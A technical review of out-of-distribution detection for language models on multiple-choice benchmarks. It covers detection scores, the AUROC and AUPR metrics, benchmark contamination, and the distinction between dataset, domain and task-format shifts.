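# Dataset, domain and task-format shift in multiple-choice evaluation of language models

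## Multiple-choice tests and the detection of unfamiliar questions

A multiple-choice test for a language model is a collection of questions, each with a short list of possible answers. Researchers like these tests because a program can mark them. They also use them to study whether a model adapted to one collection can help detect questions from elsewhere. Questions from the collection the model was adapted to are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector is a rule that gives each question a score, meant to be higher for OOD questions than for ID ones. A detector's performance depends a good deal on which OOD questions the researcher picks, since they may differ from the ID questions in who collected them, their subject matter, or how they are posed and scored.

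### How a language model answers

*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA (OBQA), a set of elementary science questions. One question is which of these would let the most heat through: (A) a pair of jeans, (B) a steel spoon, (C) cotton candy or (D) a cotton hat. The answer is B, because steel is a metal and metals conduct heat.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* The network's layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A matrix converts the hidden state into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides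 the result by the sum of all the exponentials to give probabilities.

To ask a model the spoon question, a researcher writes out the question and its lettered options and ends the text with "Answer:", so that the next token should be a letter. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper behind the MMLU benchmark, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. Suppose the four logits are 2, 4, 1 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.4, 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, and dividing each by the total of 67.4 gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.04, so the model's answer is B. The total includes only the four letters, so K, the number of answer options the researcher scores, is 4.

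Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, let chat models write a short reply, searched it for the answer letter, and recorded that letter's probability among all tokens in the vocabulary. An evaluation can also score the wording of each option instead of its letter, and *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports MMLU accuracy both ways.

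In multiple-choice tests, the meaning of each answer letter changes from question to question. "B" may stand for a steel spoon in one question and for air pressure in a question about barometers. By contrast, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, has ten outputs, each of which always stands for the same category. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, argues that this difference makes multiple-choice answering a poor match for the image classification from which many detection methods come. A classifier of cats and dogs has no correct output for a picture of a lorry, but a model tuned on science questions may well answer an unfamiliar question about law correctly, since one of the four letters is still the right answer.

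### Fine-tuning, and what counts as familiar

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set. With multiple-choice questions, it adjusts the network's weights to make the correct letter more probable. For example, McNamara fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on OpenBookQA (OBQA) for 10,080 steps of four questions each, or about eight passes through the 4,957 training questions. OBQA's held-out test questions then serve as the in-distribution (ID) set, and any other question collection is a candidate for the out-of-distribution (OOD) set.

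A detector is useful in practice because models tend to fail without warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a diagnostic model that stays confident on difficult cases when it should pass them to a person. Plaut and colleagues want language models to recognise unfamiliar situations and decline to answer if necessary. They gave models one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducted one or two points for a wrong answer. Models that abstained whenever their answer's probability fell below a threshold scored substantially better, and 20 labelled questions were enough to set the threshold. However, that experiment concerns wrong answers, and Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate problems, so success at one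 does not guarantee success at the other.

For a small classifier trained from scratch, the training set determines what is in-distribution (ID). A language model, however, is trained on much of the web before fine-tuning, and that data may have included the supposedly unfamiliar questions. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes true out-of-distribution (OOD) data as hard to define for such models. Its main experiments on this point start from a model trained from scratch on stories without typos, so that a typo is certain to be new to it.

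Two studies have measured contamination in question sets. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut test questions into overlapping 50-character strings, searched for them in large text corpora, and called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings turned up. Of the 24 benchmarks they checked, 12 showed non-trivial contamination, which reached 40% in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter test on four models that had only been pretrained. After answering a question, each model kept generating text, and a different test question counted as leaked only if that text reproduced its full wording, options and answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the OBQA test set, and the other three models reproduced none of it. All four reproduced hardly any questions from ARC, a collection of school science questions.

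A model can have seen a question without being able to recite it, so a zero in the second test does not establish that the question was absent from pretraining. Still, a researcher who tuned all four models on OBQA and tested them on ARC would be using the same labels, "ID" and "OOD", for models with quite different earlier exposure to the questions. Sometimes the overlap is deliberate. FLAN-T5's training data included both OBQA and CommonsenseQA, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), so neither is new to it, whichever one a researcher tunes it on afterwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. In such experiments, "ID" is best read as "from the same source as the fine-tuning questions", which is a narrower claim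 than "familiar to the model".

### Scores that serve as detectors

The simplest detector uses the maximum probability, the largest of the option probabilities (0.81 for the spoon question). Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it tends to be lower for OOD inputs, so its negative can serve as the OOD score. They also warned against reading it as a literal degree of confidence, because an image classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average maximum probability of 91%.

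Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities of all the options, and it is highest when those probabilities are equal. The spoon question has an entropy of 0.97 bits, out of a maximum of 2 bits for four options. With five options the maximum is 2.32 bits, so entropies computed with different values of K are not on the same scale.

Perplexity measures how improbable the text of a question is under the model, regardless of the answer. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares this kind of score with confidence scores on 14 pairs of English datasets and finds that each does better on a different kind of shift.

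Mahalanobis distance works on the hidden state, and measures how far a question lies from the average ID question, allowing for how widely ID questions spread in each direction. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, write the score as

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the hidden state for the new input, μ is the mean over ID inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, with a small constant added along its diagonal. If z were a single number, the score would be the squared distance from the mean in units of standard deviation, so an input three standard deviations out would score 9. An earlier version, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), uses a separate mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest.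 Barkley and colleagues need no class labels, which suits multiple-choice questions better, because the questions whose answer happens to be "B" have no subject in common.

These scores draw on different amounts of information. Liang and colleagues order the points at which one can observe a model's uncertainty. They place the hidden state before the token probabilities, which are computed from it. The hidden state has thousands of entries and there are only four answer-letter probabilities, so a question's subject could be clear in the hidden state but leave no trace in those probabilities. Another score, vacuity, described in its own section below, divides K by the total evidence that a specially trained model assigns to the options.

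### AUROC and AUPR

Turning a detector's scores into decisions requires a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance without one. It equals the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input scores higher than a random in-distribution (ID) input, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score lower than ID inputs.

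Suppose three ID questions have scores of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, and three OOD questions have scores of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60. The OOD question at 0.20 scores higher than one ID question, and the other two score higher than all three. The OOD score is therefore higher in seven of the nine ID–OOD pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring all six would not change it.

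AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. With OOD as the positive class, a detector flags every question that scores at or above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD questions that are flagged. With questions ranked from highest score to lowest, a common estimate of the area averages the precision at each OOD question. In the example, the order is OOD, OOD, ID, ID, OOD, ID. Precision at the three OOD questions is 1, 1 and 3/5, so AUPR is 0.87.

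Now put ten copies of each ID question into the test and leave the detector alone. AUROC is still 7/9, since each OOD question beats the same fraction of ID questions as before. But twenty ID questions now stand above the last OOD question, precision there falls to 3/23, and AUPR drops to 0.71. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas that show where the difference comes from. With OOD as the positive class, they read

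AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPR = 1 − P(ID) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here t is the score of an OOD input, E is the average over all OOD inputs, and FPR(t) is the fraction of ID inputs that score above t. P(ID), the share of ID inputs in the test, appears only in the second formula, where it also affects the denominator because the denominator pools ID and OOD inputs.

The choice of positive class also affects AUPR. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* against tweets and got an AUROC of 0.80. The AUPR was 0.98 with newspaper text as the positive class and 0.41 with tweets. A random detector would have scored 0.92 and 0.08, so the 0.98 is only 0.06 above chance. In McNamara's experiments, ID is the positive class, and OBQA's 500 test questions are compared with 1,172 from ARC-Challenge or 2,376 from ARC-Easy. Chance-level AUPR is therefore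 about 0.30 with ARC-Challenge and 0.17 with ARC-Easy.

Hendrycks and Gimpel considered AUROC less than ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, a common opinion that McDermott and colleagues dispute. They show that AUPR is not generally better under imbalance, and that it differs from AUROC by giving more weight to corrections among the highest scores than to corrections further down. AUROC seems the safer choice for comparing OOD question sets, if only because the size of a published test set depends on how people happened to collect it.

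### The question sets

Six collections recur in this literature.

| Set | Subject | Origin | Options | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | Elementary science | Crowd workers, from a list of science facts | 4 | 5,957 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, grades 3–9 | Standardized tests | 3–5, nearly always 4 | 5,197 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, grades 3–9 | Standardized tests | 3–5, nearly always 4 | 2,590 |
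| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | Crowd workers, from a graph of concepts | 5 | 12,247 |
| MMLU | 57 subjects, from law to mathematics | Practice questions found online | 4 | 15,908 |
| MedMCQA | Medicine, 21 subjects | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests | 4 | 193,155 |

For OBQA, Mihaylov and colleagues showed each worker one of 1,326 science facts and asked for a question that combined it with a piece of common knowledge. Workers had to revise any question that a simple text-retrieval program or a simple word-association program could answer. At least four out of five other workers then had to answer each question correctly.

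ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of questions written for schoolchildren. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) divided them by a similar test. A question went into the Challenge set if a retrieval program and a word co-occurrence program both got it wrong, and into the Easy set otherwise. The barometer question is in the Easy set because sentences linking barometers with air pressure are common on the web. The two sets have a similar spread of school grades, so the division reflects whether the two simple programs failed and has little to do with subject. McNamara counted exactly four options in 99.52% of ARC questions.

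CommonsenseQA differs from the other datasets in format, with five options per question. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) took concepts from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday relations, and gave workers one source concept, such as a river, with three related ones, such as a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. For each related concept, the workers wrote a question that it answered and the other two did not. They then added two more wrong answers to each question.

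Hendrycks and colleagues had students gather the MMLU questions from freely available material, including practice questions for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. Researchers often use only part of MMLU. McNamara's "MMLU Math", for example, combines high-school mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. For *MedMCQA*, Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) discarded every question that did not have four options. They also split the questions by exam, using mock tests for training and real entrance exams for testing, so even a model tuned and tested only on MedMCQA is tested on questions from a different source than its training questions.

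## What changes when the dataset, the domain or the format changes

When a model is tuned on OBQA and tested on ARC, the questions come from a new source but cover much the same science. Testing it on MMLU mathematics also changes the subject, and testing it on CommonsenseQA adds a fifth answer option. Machine learning's older terms for differences between training and test data classify them by which part of a probability distribution changes, so they usually don't distinguish a new source from a new subject.

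### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let the input x be the full text of a question with its options, and let the label y be the correct letter. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of x and y. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) use "dataset shift" for any difference in this distribution between training and testing. Below, "distribution change" refers to any such difference, and "dataset shift" refers only to a change of question collection while subject and format stay roughly the same.

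The joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define the main types of shift by which factor changes:

- In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same.
- In label shift, which they call prior probability shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same.
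- In concept shift, p(y | x) changes and p(x) stays the same.

They wrote partly to clear up confusion over terminology. They found six other names for the general phenomenon, and one published definition of covariate shift in which p(y | x) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. They also tie the definitions to the direction of cause and effect. Covariate shift applies where x determines y, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift applies where y determines x, as a disease determines its symptoms. They considered the problem impossible to solve at the time if both factors change at once.

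Amos Storkey's opening chapter in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book gives a public smoking ban as an example of covariate shift. The ban changes how much people smoke, but not the cancer risk of a person with given habits, so a model with the right p(y | x) needs no correction. Such a shift may be hard to detect from a model's confidence, because a model that answers the new inputs as well as the old ones may be equally confident about both.

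In a multiple-choice test, the answer key gives each question one correct letter, so p(y | x) is 1 for that letter and 0 for the others. Replacing OBQA with ARC or MMLU mathematics changes the questions, but the key still marks the correct option. Both replacements are therefore covariate shifts, and the older scheme does not distinguish them further.

Label shift is harder to separate from covariate shift here. To make a four-option version of CommonsenseQA, McNamara removed every question whose correct answer was E, roughly a fifth of the set. Taken alone, that removal is a label shift, since p(y) changes while the questions for each remaining answer stay the same. But every remaining question keeps its correct letter, so p(y | x) is unchanged and the removal is also a covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning's textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that both descriptions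 can hold when the label is deterministic. The direction of cause and effect doesn't decide between them either, because CommonsenseQA's workers wrote each question to fit a given answer, whereas a test-taker works from the question to the answer.

Concept shift requires the same text to have different correct answers in different collections. For example, the question "At how many degrees does water freeze?" might offer (A) 0, (B) 32, (C) 100 and (D) 212. The correct answer might be B in an American collection and A in a European one. This can happen whenever a collection relies on an unstated convention, but it is probably rare in published science questions, whose writers try to make them unambiguous.

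### Source, subject and format as causes

Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the causes of shift, such as biased sampling and changing environments, from the shifts themselves. The same distinction helps with question sets. Covariate, label and concept shift are changes in the probabilities, and a new source, subject or format can cause them.

McNamara found detection weak on ARC and stronger on MMLU mathematics, and calls for evaluations to distinguish dataset shift, domain shift and task-format shift. McNamara also asks whether a question with five options is out-of-distribution for a model that has learned to choose among four, a possibility termed "task OOD", but does not answer the question or formally define the three shifts.

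The following working model supplies one. It is a proposal made here and comes from none of the works cited. An item has a subject area s, a collection process c and a format f, and arises in two steps:

q ~ p(q | s, c)

(x, y) = f(q), with y in Y_f

In the first step, people write or select content q, which consists of a question, its correct answer and some wrong ones. The symbol ~ means that q is a random draw from the distribution to the right of the symbol. In the second step, the format turns q into a prompt x and a correct answer y, which belongs to a set of permitted answers Y_f. The format also includes the rule for scoring a model's output over that set.

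A dataset shift changes the collection process c, a domain shift changes the domain s, and a task-format shift changes the format f. In OBQA, the domain is elementary science. The collection process includes the list of science facts, the workers who wrote questions from it, and the checks that removed some of those questions. The format is four lettered options with one correct answer.

The collection process is worth treating as a separate variable because two samples of the same kind of text can differ a great deal. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, trained part-of-speech taggers on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on two published samples of tweets. The best version of one tagger scored 97.9% on held-out newspaper text, 92.3% on one Twitter sample and 67.2% on the other. In the easier sample, 28% of the words were absent from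 the training data, compared with 52% in the harder one. Accuracy differed more between the two Twitter samples than between the newspaper text and the easier sample, so "Twitter" alone would have been a poor description of either test set. The topics of the tweets may also have differed, so the collection process may not explain the whole gap.

Data collection also includes filtering, such as the test that divides ARC-Easy from ARC-Challenge. Storkey's chapter uses the term "sample selection bias" for cases where a rule excludes part of the data before anyone uses it.

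### When the set of answers changes

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), and its definition assumes that y ranges over the same set before and after. Adding a fifth option changes that set from {A, B, C, D} to {A, B, C, D, E}. The four-option distribution is undefined for E, rather than zero, so we cannot say whether p(y | x) has changed until we decide how to extend the old distribution to the new set.

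Adding an answer option can lower the model's top probability and raise its entropy, which detectors count as signs of unfamiliar input, even when its preferences among the original options stay the same. In the spoon question, the model's logits were 2, 4, 1 and 1, which gave B a probability of 0.81 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. If a fifth option, a wool scarf, has a logit of 1 and the other four logits do not change, the sum of the exponentials rises from 67.4 to 70.1, B's probability falls to 0.78, and the entropy rises to 1.17 bits. The model still prefers B over each of the original alternatives exactly as strongly as before.

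In a real test the logits would change too, because the scarf is now part of the prompt. But a researcher can also change the set of answers through the scoring alone, by taking the softmax over five letters for a question that has only four options. The input x then stays the same. McNamara traced a case of this in published code for ARC. It counts as task-format shift because the format includes the scoring rule.

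Some format changes are milder because they keep a one-to-one match between labels. If a test labels its options 1 to 4 instead of using letters, each digit corresponds to one letter, so the two distributions can be compared after relabelling. Reordering the options keeps the same set of letters. Adding an option or asking for a free-text reply breaks this match.

The size of the output set also depends on whether the researcher rescales the probabilities of the K answer letters to sum to 1. If so, adding a fifth option changes the output set. Plaut and colleagues instead take the answer's probability from the model's full vocabulary, which already contains "E", so a fifth option would change only the input. Similarly, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) point out in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that if the prompt states the task, a change of task becomes a change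 of input, which a model may be able to handle without further training.

Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, define a task as a label space together with p(y | x). By that definition, a new label space makes a new task, so the answer to McNamara's five-option question is that five options instead of four would be "task OOD". The definition is reasonable, but it makes a bad test of a detector. A one-line program that counts the options would perfectly separate four-option and five-option questions, so a detector's success at this wouldn't show whether it can recognise unfamiliar science.

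### The usual pairs

The table applies the working model to the pairs that recur in evaluations, with two further pairs for comparison.

| Tuned on → tested on | Collection | Subject | Options | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA → ARC | New | School science in both | 4 → nearly always 4 | Dataset |
| OBQA → MMLU mathematics | New | Elementary science → mathematics | 4 → 4 | Domain and dataset |
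| OBQA → CommonsenseQA | New | Science → everyday knowledge, with overlap | 4 → 5 | Dataset and format |
| OBQA → the same items with an added option | Same | Same | 4 → 5 | Format |
| ARC-Easy → ARC-Challenge | Same kind of exams, opposite result of the filter | Same | Nearly always 4 | Dataset |
| MMLU law → MMLU mathematics | Same project, different exams | Law → mathematics | 4 → 4 | Mostly domain |

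The format varies a little even within ARC. Among all 7,787 questions, McNamara found 22 with three options and 15 with five. Others label their options with digits, including 22 of the 1,172 test questions in ARC-Challenge and 98 of the 2,376 in ARC-Easy. One of McNamara's two implementations drops the questions with digits, while the other keeps them and matches options by position. These variations probably have little effect on an average over the whole set, but a detector that reacted strongly to digits could benefit from the digit labels.

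The CommonsenseQA entry involves more judgement. The table does not list a domain shift between it and OBQA because both datasets draw on common knowledge, but someone who thinks of OBQA as purely a science test could reasonably add "domain" to that row. The two datasets clearly differ in format.

It is also hard to change only the format. If a fifth option is added to a four-option question and its writer works differently from the original question writers, the item now comes partly from a new collection process. A fixed phrase such as "none of these" avoids new subject matter but makes the fifth option easy to recognise. Going from five options to four by removing the questions whose answer is E changes which questions are in the test.

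The MMLU mathematics row matters most for interpreting the results. Both the subject and the collection are new, so a high detection score there does not show which one the detector responded to. University algebra questions also contain more symbols and numerical options than questions about everyday objects such as steel spoons. Comparing subjects within MMLU comes closer to isolating the domain, though the students who assembled MMLU took different subjects from different exams.

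### Background, semantic and other classifications

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides shifts according to the features that change. It assumes that any representation of an input splits into semantic features φ_s, which depend on the label, and background features φ_b, which do not:

p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), and p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s)

In film reviews, "beautifully" is a semantic feature because it indicates a positive label, and "movie" is a background feature. Moving from film to book reviews is therefore mainly a background shift. In a typical semantic shift, an input belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as when a flight-booking system receives a request for a meal voucher.

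When the labels are option letters, the division between background and semantic shift classes almost every change as background. Knowing that a question concerns heat or algebra doesn't help predict whether its answer is B, so subject matter is a background feature, and so are most traces of who wrote the question. Moves from OBQA to ARC and from OBQA to MMLU mathematics are therefore both background shifts. The only possible new class is a new letter, so an added option would count as a semantic shift even though its meaning may be ordinary. The division was designed for labels with stable meanings, and it suits sentiment or topic classification much better.

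*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* excludes inputs from a different task, on the grounds that users usually know what a system is for. It also classifies each pair of datasets by its most prominent shift. Of its three datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, one has two labels and the others have three, but every pair among them is classified as a background shift. That is a fair summary of the main difference, but it omits the change in label set. The table above includes such changes by listing every shift in a pair.

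In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. They define semantic shift as any change in p(y | x), whether or not p(x) also changes. Their example, a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, has no obvious equivalent in multiple-choice tests.

Hupkes and colleagues offer the closest match to the distinction between dataset, domain and format. They reviewed 449 papers containing 619 experiments and classified each experiment on five axes. Two of these separate the cause of a shift (the type of generalisation under study) from its effect (the part of the probability distribution that shifts). Their "robustness", "domain" and "task" types correspond roughly to dataset, domain and format. Robustness, in their sense, usually involves differences in how people collected the data, which are often unintended and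 hard to spot. Their "label shift" means a change in p(y | x), which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift.

Another of their axes records where a shift comes from. The shift between OBQA and ARC is natural, since nobody designed one as a variation on the other. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge result from an artificial split of one question set, and adding an answer option produces a generated shift. The axis is useful because it tracks how much control the researcher has over the shift. They also keep a category of "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ. Evaluations in which a second question set is called OOD only because it has a different name would belong there.

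### The dispute over "domain"

"Domain shift" has had at least three meanings. Storkey's chapter uses it for a change in measurement or description, where an underlying quantity x₀ stays the same but the function that turns it into the observed x changes. For example, two cameras may record the same scene with different brightness curves. In the working model above, this is closer to a change of format than a change of subject. Ramponi and Plank report that language researchers typically use "domain shift" for what others call dataset shift in the broad sense. They also formally define a domain as a feature space together with a distribution p(x) over it. Taken literally, this definition makes every new question collection, including ARC, a new domain.

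Plank argues that the word "domain" is overloaded. Some authors use it for differences in vocabulary, and others for style, genre and medium. Plank suggests thinking instead of a "variety space" whose many dimensions, some of them unknown, include topic, genre, dialect and the writer's age. A dataset is a sample from this space, and a domain is a region of it in which some texts are more typical than others. Ramponi and Plank recommend replacing "domain" with "variety". They mention that the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, which researchers have almost universally treated as news, also contains reviews and some prose.

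The narrower usage of "domain" also has a precedent in *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020), a thesis that adopts Plank's picture but uses the word only for differences of topic. This report uses it similarly, for a change in subject matter or kind of text, and uses "dataset" for differences in who collected the questions.

Even topic and genre are hard to identify. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had 12 people label 9,124 sentences and 1,796 five-sentence passages, with three people judging each item. The labelers chose from 11 genres and from the topics of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

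| What people labelled | Single sentences | Five-sentence passages |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (11) | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Broad topic (10) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Narrow topic (100) | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Some of the disagreement comes from lack of context. The sentence "Is that all that's left?" came from a work of fiction, but all three people labelled it as conversation. Longer passages improved agreement on genre but not on topic. Barrett and colleagues attribute this partly to the "no topic" label, which people often agreed on for short sentences and used less for passages. Even so, agreement on ten broad topics was too low, with a kappa of 0.52, for the boundaries between subjects to be sharp.

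The difficulty of assigning questions to domains is a real objection to "domain shift" as a category, but it applies more to single items than to whole collections. People may disagree about whether one question belongs to physics or everyday life and still agree that OBQA and college algebra cover different subjects. Collections are harder to separate when their subjects overlap, as with OBQA and CommonsenseQA. For such pairs, naming the two subjects is more informative than arguing over whether the difference amounts to a domain shift.

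A second objection is that the three shifts overlap. Some overlap is intended, because s, c and f are separate variables and two datasets can differ in all three. The more serious worry is that they tend to change together. Mathematics questions come from mathematics exams, which have their own authors and their own habits in writing wrong answers, so a researcher who picks a new subject usually gets a new collection process too. Labelling the shifts only shows which differences a comparison mixes together. Separating them takes an experiment that changes one while holding the others fixed.

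The three also differ in how easy they are to check. A short program can count the options in every question and compare that number with the K used in scoring. The collection process can be looked up if the dataset's creators described their sources and filters. Only subject matter depends on judgement, so disagreements about "domain" are no reason to leave the other two unreported.

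## What near and far mean, and what limits detection

Researchers call an out-of-distribution (OOD) set "near-OOD" if it closely resembles the in-distribution (ID) data and "far-OOD" if it hardly resembles them. McNamara suggests that ARC may be near-OOD for a model tuned on OBQA and that MMLU mathematics may be far-OOD, which would explain why detection was weaker on ARC. That explanation depends on what "near" means, and studies define it in conflicting ways.

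### Near and far in image recognition

McNamara takes the distinction between near and far from a study of image classifiers, *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020). Winkens and colleagues point out that choosing an OOD test set is subjective. They call a set near if its distribution is "meaningfully similar" to the ID distribution and far if the two are unrelated. For example, a medical system will often receive data from patients with unusual combinations of diseases (near-OOD) but seldom from a completely broken sensor (far-OOD).

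To measure similarity, they propose the confusion log probability (CLP). They train several classifiers on labelled images from both datasets together, with the classes of both as possible answers. They then show these classifiers new OOD images and record how much probability goes to the ID classes:

c_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_j p_j(k | x)

CLP = log [ (1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} Σ_{k in C} c_k(x) ]

Here N is the number of classifiers (five in the paper's experiments), p_j(k | x) is the probability that classifier j gives to class k for image x, D is the set of OOD test images, and C is the set of ID classes. A high CLP means the classifiers often mistake OOD images for ID ones, so the OOD set is near.

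With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, leopards from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, have a CLP of −1.93, and oak trees have a CLP of −5.34. If the logarithm is natural, the classifiers gave CIFAR-10 classes, which include cats and dogs, about 15% of the probability for leopards and about 0.5% for oak trees. The table gives the range of CLP over the OOD classes in three pairs of datasets, with the AUROC of three detectors. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

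| ID → OOD | CLP | Label | Maximum probability | Gram matrices | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | Near | 0.771 | 0.679 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | Near and far | 0.864 | 0.790 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | Far | 0.899 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The first two rows have the same two datasets in opposite roles, and their values differ because CLP is asymmetric. The Gram-matrix detector, which uses correlations among a network's internal features, is the worst of the three on the near pair but ties for best on the far pair, a difference that averaging over the pairs would hide.

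CLP is hard to apply to multiple-choice questions because "A" to "D" are not classes of question. However, Winkens and colleagues note that summing over the ID classes reduces the task to telling ID from OOD, so a classifier trained to tell OBQA from ARC could give a similar measure. That classifier would train on examples from both sets, but most detectors train only on ID data, so a set that is far by this measure may still be hard to detect.

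CLP is also continuous, with no natural boundary between near and far. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) drops the minus sign and sets the boundary at 6.5, labelling pairs whose range crosses it "near & far". It computes a separate CLP for each ID class, so its threshold doesn't transfer directly to the values above.

Studies can agree on a label but disagree on the reason for it. *FlowCon* (2024) also classes CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 as near, on the grounds that the images change but their meaning does not. It describes the two datasets as sharing classes, while Winkens and colleagues call the classes mutually exclusive.

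Image benchmarks now tend to label test sets as near or far in advance. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) uses version 1.5 of OpenOOD, a standard suite of image tests, because it separates near sets from far ones. *RankOOD* (2025) also reports near and far results in separate tables. For maximum probability on near sets, it reports an AUROC of 0.88 with CIFAR-10 as the reference and 0.80 with CIFAR-100.

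A fixed "near" or "far" label can still be misleading. De la Jara and colleagues examined four collections that earlier tests had treated as far-OOD relative to ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, and found that one contained a duplicate of an ImageNet picture. On one measure of similarity, a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 93.7% to 99.3% of the supposedly far ones.

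### How text studies draw the line

Some text studies classify shifts as near or far by whether the questions or sentences come from the same dataset. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) create near sets by holding out some classes of a dataset, such as some of the intents in a collection of user requests, and use other datasets as far sets. Their near sets are similar in style but differ in meaning, whereas *FlowCon* calls a pair near for the opposite reason. They use CLINC150 in both kinds of comparison, treating its held-out intents as near to the rest of CLINC150 and the whole collection as far from a set of newsgroup posts.

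Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, a software library for classifying text, use a ladder of four levels:

- Close: held-out classes from the same broad category as the ID classes.
- Mid: held-out classes from other broad categories in the same dataset.
- Far: texts from another dataset in a different domain.
- Very far: computer-generated gibberish.

They use the ladder to build their test sets, with equal numbers of examples from each available level. But they report one OOD score for the mixture, so readers can't tell from it which levels were hard.

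The ladder develops an earlier grouping from *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023), which relied on human intuition about topic, task and sentence correctness to judge similarity. The in-distribution set was news headlines in seven categories. Headlines from ten other categories counted as near, and so did tweets on similar topics, even though they came from another dataset. Film, hotel and restaurant reviews counted as far, and texts in other languages as "distinct".

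These rules give different results for the pairs in this report. In the table, MMLU's subjects count as classes, and law and mathematics fall in different broad categories.

| Rule | OBQA → ARC | OBQA → MMLU mathematics | MMLU law → MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near if both parts come from one dataset | Far | Far | Near |
| Four-level ladder | No level fits | Far | Mid |
| Near if the topics are similar | Near | Far | Far |

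ARC is not on the ladder because it is another dataset in the same domain. McNamara's suggestion follows the last rule, since both datasets contain multiple-choice science questions. That is a sensible reading of "resembles", but a reader used to the first rule would expect ARC to be the easy case.

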